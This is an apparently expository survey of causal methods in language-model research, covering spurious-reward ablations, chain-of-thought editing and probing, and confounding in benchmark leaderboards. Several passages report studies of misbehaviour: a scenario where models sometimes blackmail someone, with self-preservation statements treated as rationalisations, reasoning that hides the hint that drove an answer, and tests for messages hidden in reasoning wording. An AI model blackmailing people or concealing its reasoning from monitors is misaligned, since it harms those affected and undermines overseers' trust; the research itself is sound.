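Measured efficiency growth also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of "mixture-of-experts" transformers, which use only some of their parameters for each token, trained with more computation every year. Their efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant 2× advantage.

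### Placebo ablations and random rewards

Leaving out a training stage removes everything in it at once, including the extra practice and the exposure to a certain kind of question. A placebo ablation keeps an ingredient's form but destroys the content that is supposed to produce the effect, as a sugar pill keeps the routine of taking medicine without the drug.

The best-known example concerns reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. Normally, a model writes several answers to each problem, a program gives a reward of 1 to correct answers and 0 to the rest, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) gave rewards for reasons other than correctness. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, which solved 49.4% of the problems in the MATH-500 test before this training.

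| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The most common of the model's own 64 answers | 27.1 points |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| The toss of a coin | 21.4 points |
| Putting the answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

An ordinary ablation would compare training on correct rewards with no further training, and would show a gain of 29.1 points. Compared with random rewards, correct rewards add only 7.7 points. When Shao and colleagues gave no rewards at all, the model did not change, but the arithmetic of the method guarantees that result.

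#### Why random rewards might help

In a revised version of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a rule that limits how far one update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token at 2% can rise only to about 2.4%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. Random updates could then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do instead of cancelling out, even though the rewards carry no information about which answers are right.

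One such tendency in this model is to reason by writing code, which it cannot run. After training with spurious rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Before training, the model got 60.9% of its answers right when it wrote code and 28.0% when it did not. If those two rates had stayed the same, raising the share of code to 90% would have increased overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, or about 8 points. The switch to code alone therefore probably explains less than half of the 21.4-point gain. It does seem to be a cause, because prompting the model to write code also raised its score.

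Other researchers dispute parts of this account:

- **The baseline.** Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning improves reasoning, it should at least beat the score that the original model gets with a few worked examples in its prompt, which cost nothing. Shao and colleagues themselves found that the model's initial score was very sensitive to the prompt.
- **Contamination.** The model may have seen the test problems during its earlier training. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate, reports that the model could complete 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a test without this problem, only correct rewards gave stable gains.
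- **Clipping.** *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how widely the model spreads its choices. Another study in the review found the bias from clipping too small to guide learning, and saw gains in models outside the Qwen family.

*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules.

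Correct and random rewards could also raise the MATH-500 score in different ways, just as either Suzy's rock or Billy's could break the bottle, so a strong placebo effect does not show that they work the same way. AIME 2025 helps to tell them apart because its competition problems were written after the models' training data. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on this test, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, so whatever the random rewards brought out was much less useful on new problems.

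#### What this implies about pretraining

Spurious rewards nearly always failed to help models outside the Qwen family, and the OLMo 2 models improved substantially only with correct rewards. Shao and colleagues conclude that the difference comes at least partly from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text. They argue that this stage gave the Qwen models habits that later training could amplify. But model families differ in many other ways, so this comparison alone is weak evidence.

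*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) provides better evidence by comparing checkpoints of one model, OLMo 2. The later checkpoint changed more than the earlier one when both trained on identical answers with identical random rewards, so the rewards could not have caused the difference.

In another experiment, the "problems" were strings of random tokens, and the results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem preceded them. The rewards again contained no information about correctness, so the instruction's effect must have depended on something the model had already learned.

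There is no need to run the ablation that removes pretraining altogether. A network with random parameters would almost never write a correct answer, so training would have nothing to build on and the whole gain of 29.1 points would disappear. Pretraining would therefore be necessary for the gain under any reward, but this would not explain why one reward worked better than another.

Whether pretraining is only a precondition depends on the comparison. A developer who has already chosen a pretrained Qwen model and is now choosing a reward can treat pretraining as part of the background. Only the reward varies, and on MATH-500 it makes surprisingly little difference whether the reward is correct. But if someone gives random rewards to both a Qwen model and a Llama model and asks why only one improves, the reward is part of the background, and what each model learned in pretraining may decide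 the outcome.

Many researchers have tested new rewards only on Qwen models, where a large gain may not depend on what the reward measures. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating such tests on other model families. Training the same Qwen model with random rewards would also help, by showing how much of the gain depends on what the new reward measures.

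## Deleting and changing steps in a model's written reasoning

A language model writes its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before its answer, but processing the question may have already determined that answer. Researchers can investigate this by editing the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes, which requires no retraining.

### Three possible structures

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?*, describe several ways in which the prompt, the reasoning and the answer could be connected. In a causal chain, the prompt affects the reasoning, and the reasoning alone determines the answer. With a common cause, the prompt produces the reasoning and the answer separately. In the mixed case, both routes operate. These structures predict different results when a researcher edits the reasoning and leaves the prompt alone:

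| Edit | Causal chain | Common cause | Both routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | Answer changes if the missing steps mattered | No change | Answer changes on some questions |
| Corrupt a step | Answer follows the error | No change | Answer follows the error on some questions |
| Replace it with reasoning for another answer | The other answer | No change | Depends on which route is stronger |
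| Paraphrase it | No change | No change | No change |

Paraphrasing cannot distinguish the structures, but it tests whether the exact wording matters, as it would if a model hid information in its choice of words. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), which also introduced several of the other tests, Tamera Lanham and colleagues paraphrased the beginning of the reasoning and let the model continue. On most tasks, the more they paraphrased, the more often the model reached its original answer. Paraphrasing would have destroyed any message hidden in the wording, so such messages were probably not important.

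Bao and colleagues changed the reasoning and the prompt separately. The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy on long additions and on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| What they changed | Addition | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 74.2% |
| Supplied correct reasoning | 76.8% | 100% |
| Replaced numbers in the reasoning at random | 76.4% | 1.8% |
| Kept the reasoning, but suggested a wrong answer in the prompt | 22.8% | 74.6% |

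The addition results suggest a common cause, and the GSM8K results suggest a causal chain. Across 24 combinations of model and task, Bao and colleagues found both routes in ten, only a common cause in five and only a chain in four. In the other five, neither edit had a significant effect. They classified the cases by statistical significance, so a route they counted as absent may just be weak. The models are also old, and *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with checkable answers strengthens the route from reasoning to answer.

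### What corrupting a step measures

GPT-3.5 could also have produced the GSM8K results by copying the last number in the reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) tested this explanation on other models. Corrupting the last third of the reasoning lowered the accuracy of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model by 76 points when the reasoning ended with a line such as "The answer is 24". Without that line, the same corruption lowered accuracy by only 4 points. A researcher who tested only the standard format, which includes the answer line, would have concluded that the important computation happens near the end.

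Garcia also gave models correct reasoning that ended with a wrong answer line. The accuracy of models with about seven billion parameters fell to nearly zero, but a 32-billion-parameter model followed the wrong line only about 1% of the time. These experiments test how a model reads finished reasoning, which may differ from how it uses reasoning as it writes. When Garcia interrupted models during their own reasoning, fewer than 5% of answers had been settled early.

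Answer lines do not explain every result. In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (2026), removing sentences that state the answer made little difference. When the experimenters swapped the answer's keywords for those of a wrong option, the model chose that option only 6–8% of the time. So researchers need to check each study's format. Garcia also recommends testing the model on the question alone. If it does as well without any reasoning, its resistance to corrupted steps is weak evidence about how it uses them.

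In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) corrupted one step in a correct solution, deleted everything after it and let the model write the rest, including the final line. In Gemma-2-9B, the error led to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, 22.3% on multiple-choice exam questions and 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks.

The errors on GSM8K were wrong numbers or operations, while those on the other tests were misleading sentences. To separate the kind of error from the task, Jia and Mu also tried the missing combinations:

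| Task | Wrong number or operation | Misleading sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.9% | 6.5% |
| Multistep arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard | 64.5% | Roughly 19–24% |

They attribute 98.8% of the explained variation across all their data to the difficulty of the task and 0.8% to the kind of error. These percentages don't show how the two factors interact. On the harder arithmetic, a wrong number led to a wrong answer about three times as often as a misleading sentence did.

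Jia and Mu's experiment shows that one wrong step rarely determines a model's answer to an easy problem. They conclude that models ignore their own reasoning on easy tasks, but the experiment doesn't establish this. The model wrote the rest of the solution itself after the corrupted step, and its answer may have depended on those new steps.

### Resampling from a sentence

Another common test interrupts the reasoning and forces the model to answer immediately, but it can miss a step whose effect comes later. Suppose the model chooses a method in sentence 10 of a solution and finishes the calculation in sentence 60. It might guess equally badly after sentence 9 and after sentence 10, so the choice of method would seem irrelevant and the answer would be credited to sentence 60.

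Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, let the model finish instead. For each sentence S, they generated 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, where the model wrote some other sentence T. They kept the cases in which T had a different meaning from S and compared the final answers:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they become more different. Sentences that made a plan, expressed doubt or went back on an earlier step mattered most by this measure, whereas calculations had scored highest when the model was forced to answer. The study covered only 20 solutions to ten mathematics problems, all from one 14-billion-parameter model.

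Resampling has an advantage that most observational data lack. A frozen model's activations depend only on the text so far, so a sentence has the same consequences whether the model happened to write it or a researcher put it there:

P(answer | earlier text, S) = P(answer | earlier text, do(S))

The earlier text also determines any answer the model has already reached internally, so that answer is the same in both sets of continuations and cannot confound the comparison.

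This equality applies to a particular sentence in a particular place, and a researcher's own sentence may be one the model would almost never write there. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared handwritten and resampled sentences in a scenario where models sometimes blackmail someone. Handwritten sentences expressing doubts or ethical concerns had almost no effect on the blackmail rate. When the researchers resampled until the model produced a sentence with the intended meaning, the rate fell by up to 100%. So if a handwritten edit doesn't change the model's behavior, that is weak evidence that the reasoning has no effect.

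#### When deleted content comes back

A model may also restore a deleted idea a few sentences later, much as later components can compensate for an ablated attention head. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea was gone from the rest of the text. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and their absence hardly changed the outcome, so Macar and colleagues infer that they were mostly rationalisations. Planning statements were harder to remove and had larger effects.

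The result for planning is harder to interpret because the measure counts only continuations in which the idea never returns. A continuation that never returns to a blackmail plan usually describes a different course of action, so it would end without blackmail regardless of the original sentence's effect. This selection is less of a problem for the near-zero result for self-preservation, because it would more often create a difference than hide one.

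#### Moving reasoning to another prompt

A model's written reasoning can affect its answer without mentioning what influenced the reasoning. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion, that favoured a wrong answer. They took 40 pieces of reasoning that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and added the opening sentences of each to the same question without the hint. The more sentences they added, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The reasoning was a mediator because it biased the answer even when the prompt had no hint.

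The experiment does not show how much of the hint's effect passes through the reasoning. The researchers chose reasoning that had ended in the hinted answer, and reasoning that supports an answer tends to lead the model to that answer whatever prompted it. To estimate that share, they would need to transplant a random sample of the reasoning written with the hint, including cases where the model did not give the hinted answer.

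### Predicting the answer before the reasoning

Researchers can also look for the answer inside the model before it writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to predict the final answer to yes-or-no questions from the activations just before the reasoning. AUC is the probability that a probe scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B.

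| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 87.4% | 87.8% | 0.999 |
| Judging social behaviour | 89.8% | 88.6% | 0.996 |
| Judging statements about sport | 77.8% | 89.0% | 0.956 |
| Logical deduction | 65.4% | 89.6% | 0.878 |

The probe did worst where reasoning helped most, which suggests that the model works out many of its answers to the logical questions as it writes. But on the sports questions the probe did well even though reasoning raised accuracy by 11 points.

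Such results are possible because, if the prompt determines the reasoning and the reasoning determines the answer, then the prompt also predicts the answer. For example, the activations might represent which sport an athlete plays and which sport the statement describes. A probe could learn to compare the two, even though the model might make the comparison only by writing it down.

Cox and colleagues therefore also edited the reasoning. On the anachronism questions, replacing it with "..." changed at most 20% of the correct answers in each of the five models, while replacing it with misleading reasoning changed more than half. The models could reach these answers without written reasoning, but the reasoning could still override them. In ordinary runs, the reasoning usually supports the answer the model would give without it, so deleting it has little effect, just as removing a short circuit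 doesn't prevent a fire that an overturned stove would also have started.

In a further test, Cox and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations as the model wrote. This changed more answers than adding a random perpendicular direction of the same size. Sometimes the model invented a supporting fact, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball, and sometimes it drew a conclusion that did not follow from its correct premises. But the researchers changed the activations at every new token, including those of the answer, and they acknowledge that this may have affected the choice of answer directly, without altering an earlier decision. The same method had little effect on a reasoning model, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length.

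In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied two larger reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At each stage of the models' reasoning, they compared a probe, a forced answer and a monitor, which was another language model that read the text so far. On MMLU, which mainly tests recall, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start, long before the monitor could predict the answer. On harder graduate-level science questions, all three began near chance and improved together, more closely in DeepSeek-R1 than in GPT-OSS.

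They then stopped the reasoning once the probe was confident. This saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on the science questions, with similar accuracy. Stopping is an intervention, so it is better evidence that the remaining text was unnecessary than the probe's accuracy is. This experiment doesn't show whether the model needed the text it had already written.

### Computing steps or words?

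Deleting all of a model's written reasoning removes both the arguments in the text and the computation the model performs while writing it. A transformer performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each token, so a model that writes 200 tokens before answering performs much more computation than one that answers immediately. A drop in accuracy after the deletion therefore doesn't show that the arguments produced the correct answers, because the extra computation may be a precondition for a correct answer regardless of the text's content.

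A researcher can separate the effect of extra tokens from the effect of their content by replacing the reasoning with the same number of meaningless tokens. If a model solves 40% of problems with no reasoning, 55% after 200 dots and 80% after 200 tokens of reasoning, then 15 points of the gain require only the extra tokens, and the other 25 depend on what the tokens are. Bao and colleagues mention a 2024 study in which Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that models can solve some algorithmic tasks with such filler tokens in place of reasoning steps.

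The number of filler tokens matters. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the whole text with a single "...", because earlier work found non-repeating filler more reliable. This tests whether the model needs its reasoning, but it removes the computing steps that the extra tokens allowed as well as the words.

Even filler of the right length is an imperfect control, because a row of dots doesn't store intermediate results. When a model writes "carry the 1", later passes can read that result from the text. Some of the 25 points in the example could therefore come from using the text as storage. A private code that stored the same results might work equally well, even if no reader could understand it.

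#### Training on the wrong reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) used a form of placebo ablation during training to test the content of the written reasoning. They trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find the shortest path through a maze. They trained some models only on solutions, and others on solutions preceded by a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. The trace lists each square the algorithm considers, the length of the path to it and the estimated distance to the goal. For a third group, they swapped the traces between mazes, so that each trace had nothing to do with its problem.

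Models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and both did much better than models trained only on solutions. On unfamiliar kinds of maze, swapped traces often gave better results than correct ones. Researchers running an ordinary ablation would have compared correct traces with none and credited the gain to learning the search algorithm.

The experiment shows that training traces need not describe the right maze to be useful, but it leaves open whether the traces a trained model writes affect its answers. Those traces may hold useful information in a form that does not follow the rules of A*, or the model may need the extra tokens. Swapping traces between mazes when the trained model answers would test whether their content affects the answer. Replacing them with filler of equal length would test whether extra tokens are enough. The results may not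 apply to large language models, which learn what words mean before they are trained to reason.

### Longer reasoning and wrong answers

Long reasoning often accompanies wrong answers. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) reports this pattern across areas of mathematics, but difficulty is an obvious confounder. In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling* (2026), harder problems made small models write more and fail more often to produce an answer the scoring program could read. If a model writes 1,000 words on easy questions and gets 90% right, and writes 5,000 on hard ones and gets 30% right, length will predict failure even if it doesn't affect accuracy on either kind of question.

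Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for question difficulty by comparing answers to the same question. They had ten reasoning models answer each question 16 times, and subtracted the question's average from both the length and the correctness of each answer. In most models, longer reasoning still went with lower accuracy. Difficulty therefore does not explain the whole pattern, but length may still not be the cause, because an early mistake could make an attempt both longer and more likely to fail.

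Feng and colleagues found that the share of steps belonging to abandoned lines of reasoning was a better predictor of correctness. In one test, they generated 64 answers to each problem and chose the one with the smallest share. On a mathematics competition, this raised accuracy by roughly 5–13 points compared with choosing at random. They describe this as causal evidence, but choosing answers by any good predictor of correctness would raise accuracy, even if the predictor had no effect on whether an answer was correct.

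Their other test changed the reasoning. They took solutions that ended in a wrong answer, found a failed branch, cut the text off just before or just after it, and let the model continue eight times. In a third version, they replaced the branch with a short summary.

| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch removed | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
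| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| GPT-OSS 120B, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Removing the branches clearly helped in these solutions. Feng and colleagues conclude that failed branches bias later reasoning even after the model abandons them. The results with summaries suggest that the full text of a branch usually does more harm than the information that it failed, although for GPT-OSS's first branches, including the summary eliminated most of the benefit of removing the branch.

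But choosing only solutions that ended wrongly exaggerates the harm, because any passage in them is more likely than usual to have lowered the model's chance of success. Suppose that chance is 50% before a passage, and the passage raises it to 80% half the time and lowers it to 20% the other half. On average the passage changes nothing. Among solutions that end wrongly, though, four in five contain the version that lowers it, so the average chance of success after the passage is only 32%. Deleting the passage would therefore appear to raise accuracy by 18 percentage points.

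A matched control would delete passages of similar length and position from the same wrong solutions, but only passages that are not part of a failed branch. If deleting failed branches helped more, the difference would be much better evidence that abandoned reasoning is itself harmful.

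## Evaluation scores: comparisons between models and experiments on tests

Leaderboards list test scores for thousands of finished models. The scores don't show which ability developed first, and nobody assigned an ability to some models and withheld it from others. Any claim that one ability causes another therefore depends on the models being alike in everything else that matters, which they rarely are.

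### Size, selection and family resemblance

Size is the most obvious confounder, because larger models do better at nearly everything. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. They found that about 40% of the variation in scores was associated with size and about 9% with who submitted the model. They warn against reading the 9% as the effect of particular people, because the submitter stands in for unrecorded differences in training and documentation.

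Even the effect of size is less uniform than a single trend line suggests. Let β be the average gain in score from a tenfold increase in parameters, and σ² the variance of that gain between benchmarks, architectures, contributors and types of model. Hardy and colleagues define the reliability of the trend as:

β² / (β² + σ²)

They find 0.53, which makes σ about 0.94 times β. The gain from size varies between contexts by nearly as much as its average.

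A model's developer and release date are also confounders. Newer models are usually trained with more computation, newer data and better methods, so comparing them with older models can't separate the effects of these three changes. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that one dimension, general capability, closely approximates scores on 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI calls what is left after removing that dimension "Claudiness", after Anthropic's Claude models. A pattern specific to one developer's models could come from anything that developer does differently.

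Developers also choose which models to publish, and this can create an association between unrelated traits. Suppose mathematical ability and safety are unrelated, so that of 100 trained models, 25 are both strong at mathematics and safe, 25 are only strong at mathematics, 25 are only safe and 25 are neither. If developers discard the last 25, half of the mathematically strong models on the leaderboard are safe, compared with all of the weak ones, so mathematical ability would seem to undermine safety.

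Selection inflates individual scores as well. If a developer tries ten equally good versions of a model on a test with random errors of about 2 points and publishes the best result, the published score will on average be 3 points too high. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites evidence that selective reporting has distorted comparisons of commercial models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers.

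Finally, 4,000 entries are not 4,000 independent observations. Many are further-trained, merged or compressed versions of a few base models, the general models that come out of pretraining. If n models come in families of m, and the scores of two members of a family have a correlation of ρ, they pin down the average score only as well as this number of unrelated models:

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 4,000 models come in families of 100 and scores within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 79. An analysis that treats all the entries as independent will therefore greatly understate the uncertainty.

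### Training on the test task

Developers train on the test task when they use knowledge about a test to prepare a model for it, for instance by adding multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data. They seldom disclose this. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) examined it as a confounder in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They do not regard it as cheating. It differs from contamination, in which the test's own questions get into the training data.

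They compared 56 base models on the multiple-choice questions of MMLU and the word problems of GSM8K. To separate date from computation, they fitted this equation:

A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computation used for pretraining, and r is the score from guessing. Accuracy starts to rise once log C passes the threshold c. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. The cutoff is November 2023 because technical reports began to mention such practices around then, and moving it by two months in either direction gave similar results.

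They then trained every model on the same material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests or about 600,000 mathematics problems, and refitted the equation. As a check, they recreated the gap by giving this training to some copies of the older models but not to others.

| Comparison | Gap on MMLU | Gap on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
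| The same, after equal training on the task | Under 1 point | Under 1 point |
| Older models with and without training on the task | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same, after further equal training | Under 1 point | Under 1 point |

The check shows that the adjustment can remove an advantage whose cause is known, and that training on the task is *enough* to produce a gap of about the right size.

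For MMLU, changing the format gives more direct evidence about what the newer models had learned. When the experimenters scored each possible answer by how likely the model was to write it, instead of listing the options as A to D, the gap shrank to 0.8 points and was no longer significant. Two other tests that normally use this kind of scoring showed no significant gap. When the experimenters turned them into multiple-choice tests, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. So newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions, but did not necessarily know more.

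The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because working through 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the format of the test. If newer models had acquired mathematical skill from similar problems, training the older models on those problems would also close the gap. The adjustment shows that the older models can catch up with little extra training, but not whether that training teaches them mathematics or only prepares them for the test.

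Training on the task is a confounder if the question is which model family has the better architecture, but a mediator if the question is why newer models score higher, because a model's date influences how its developers train it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues address the second question in an appendix, where they treat the equal training as an intervention that sets task training to the same level for all models. Any advantage that newer models still have is then the effect of date by other routes. They estimate this effect at −0.4 points on MMLU and 0.0 on GSM8K, with standard errors of 0.9 and 3.2, so the GSM8K data are compatible with a remaining effect of about 6 points in either direction.

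This analysis assumes that task training saturates, so a model that has already had plenty gains nothing from more. The assumption looks less secure on five newer benchmarks. Equal training removed nearly the whole gap on two of them but only a third of it on MMLU Pro, where the gap fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points. MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while the training questions mostly had four. With six wrong options deleted from each question, the gap after equal training was 1.6 points and no longer significant.

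### Safety scores that follow capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether benchmarks presented as measures of safety measure anything separate from general capability. They summarised each model's results on a dozen capability tests as a single number, the combination of scores that varies most between models. They ranked 26 chat models by this number and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer, and correlated the two rankings.

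| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
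| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

Capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, the first four benchmarks in the table are hardly distinct from general capability. A developer could raise these scores by training a bigger model and then announce progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing.

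They interpret a high correlation as a sign that capability is an "upstream" cause of the safety score. That is plausible for ETHICS, since a model has to understand a situation before it can judge it. But developers with more computation may also do more safety training, which would make capability and safety rise together without either affecting the other. This cannot fully explain the TruthfulQA correlation, which was still 69.7% in base models, before any training for chat. A shared format could also contribute, because TruthfulQA and several of the capability tests are multiple-choice, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that practice at that format alone can raise scores by several points.

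The choice of score matters even when measuring a single property, such as calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves with accuracy. Across chat models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 20.1% for a measure of calibration error alone. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing two ways of calibrating the same model, since accuracy hardly changes.

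The obvious remedy is to compare models of equal capability, but this removes the part of a method's effect that passes through capability. Suppose a new training method raises a truthfulness score by 6 points and a capability index by 3, and across models each point of capability goes with 2 points of truthfulness. The method has then done no better on truthfulness than other ways of making the model equally capable, which is a good reason not to call it safety research. Its total effect on truthfulness is still 6 points.

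Ren and colleagues calculated all these correlations from models available in 2024 or earlier, ranging from half a billion parameters to well over 100 billion. The correlations could be quite different among today's leading models, which are closer together in capability.

### Arrows drawn from a leaderboard

In *Discovering Hierarchical Latent Capabilities of Language Models via Causal Representation Learning*, Jin, Syrgkanis and colleagues (2025) inferred a causal order among capabilities from six benchmark scores per model on the same leaderboard. They conclude that general problem-solving affects instruction-following, which affects mathematical reasoning.

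Their main precaution is to control for the base model, which removes much of the confounding described above. For example, all fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B start from the same parameters, so differences between them cannot come from size or pretraining.

But this still leaves only correlations, and a correlation between two capabilities has no direction. Jin and colleagues get the direction from a comparison *between* base models. Suppose there are three hidden capabilities, z1, z2 and z3, in that causal order, and each also varies for reasons of its own. The independent sources of variation are then, up to a scaling factor:

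s1 = z1

s2 = z2 − w21·z1

s3 = z3 − w31·z1 − w32·z2

The first capability has no causes among the others, so none of its variation comes from them. Isolating the independent part of the second capability requires subtracting the first's effect on it. The weights w may differ between base models, because a gain in problem-solving may help instruction-following more in one base model than in another.

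For each base model, independent component analysis finds combinations of the benchmark scores that vary independently. If the theory is right, the combination for s1 should be the same in every base model, the combination for s2 should change only in how much of z1 it subtracts, and the combination for s3 may change the most. The capability whose combination stays constant therefore comes first in the order.

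This argument uses no experiments or dates. It requires the benchmark scores to be weighted sums of the capabilities, with the same weights for every base model. The causal order must be the same everywhere and free of loops, and each source of variation must act directly on only one capability. Jin and colleagues allow small violations of this last condition and look for the structure that violates it least.

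Large violations are easy to imagine, though. Someone who fine-tunes a model on carefully formatted mathematics solutions trains instruction-following and mathematics together. Skilled contributors may also produce models that are better at both. Controlling for the base model does not remove either effect, and Hardy and colleagues' 9% suggests that differences between contributors are not negligible.

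The choice of base models is another weakness. Only five of the eight most common ones showed similar patterns of scores. Jin and colleagues restricted the theory to those five and report that it fits four of them well. The graph may be right for those four, but the scores helped determine which models it had to explain.

One of their examples also shows that a correct arrow can still mislead. They suggest that instruction-following helps with mathematics partly because solutions often need a precise format. If a scoring program rejects correct answers in the wrong format, following instructions is a precondition for a good *score* but may contribute nothing to the mathematics. Marking the same answers again without regard to format would separate the effect on formatting from any effect on mathematics. Fine-tuning a base model on instructions with no mathematical content would then test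 the arrow itself.

Kearns models size as an influence on capabilities, and capabilities as an influence on test scores, with room for measurement error. Statistical models borrowed from psychology also explain scores by hidden abilities, but they ignore size because people have no parameter count. When applied to language models, they tend to produce an "ability" that is little more than a measure of size. Kearns's model predicted results on unfamiliar benchmarks better than an existing method based on scaling laws. But it too is fitted to existing leaderboard scores, and it assumes that size influences capability. Its good predictions make it useful, but they don't confirm that changing a capability would change the scores.

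### How a precondition looks in a table of scores

The models in the last two studies mostly add things up, so that a gain in one capability is worth the same whatever the level of the others. A precondition does not behave like that. Here are invented scores for eight models on two tests:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test X | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 70 | 90 | 90 |
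| Test Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 |

Every model below 60 on X scores 5 on Y. The four models above 60 score either 40 or 80 on Y, and among them the correlation between X and Y is zero. Across all eight models, however, the correlation is 0.80 and the best-fitting straight line has a slope of exactly 1, so each extra point on X seems to bring an extra point on Y.

If X is a precondition for Y, raising a model's score on X from 50 to 70 will add an average of 55 points on Y, and raising it from 70 to 90 will add nothing. The straight line wrongly predicts a gain of 20 points in both cases. An ablation that lowered model F's score on X from 70 to 50 would eliminate its ability on Y, which would make X look like the source of that ability.

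The proposal *bayesian modelling of llm capabilities from evals*, on the research funding website Manifund, would try to infer which capabilities each evaluation question needs. Its statistics would assume that a model lacking a capability should do badly on every question that requires it, while a model that has the capability may still fail because it lacks another.

MMLU scores show a real threshold of this kind. Older models score no better than guessing until pretraining reaches about 10²² operations, and then improve. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues trained the same models on 64,000 practice questions, the threshold fell to about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a twentieth of its former value. The small models had scored badly largely because they could not answer multiple-choice questions, which hid what they knew. The leaderboard data alone would have wrongly suggested that the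 knowledge itself required about 10²² operations.

#### Necessary condition analysis

The management researcher Jan Dul proposed a method for finding such patterns in 2016, called necessary condition analysis. Where regression draws a line through the middle of the data, this method draws one along the top. If high Y never occurs with low X, the upper left corner of the plot is empty, and the size of the empty area measures how much X constrains Y:

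d = empty area above the ceiling line / total area the scores span

In the example, X runs from 20 to 90 and Y from 5 to 80, so the total area is 70 × 75. No point lies above 5 on Y until X reaches 70, so the empty area is 50 × 75 and d is 0.71. By the usual conventions, a d above 0.5 is very large.

The method addresses a better question than a correlation does, but a few cases can determine the result. Adding one model with 40 on X and 80 on Y lowers d to 0.29. That model might be a real exception, or its training data might have included the questions from test Y. In a small sample, the corner may also be empty by chance, because few models have low scores on X.

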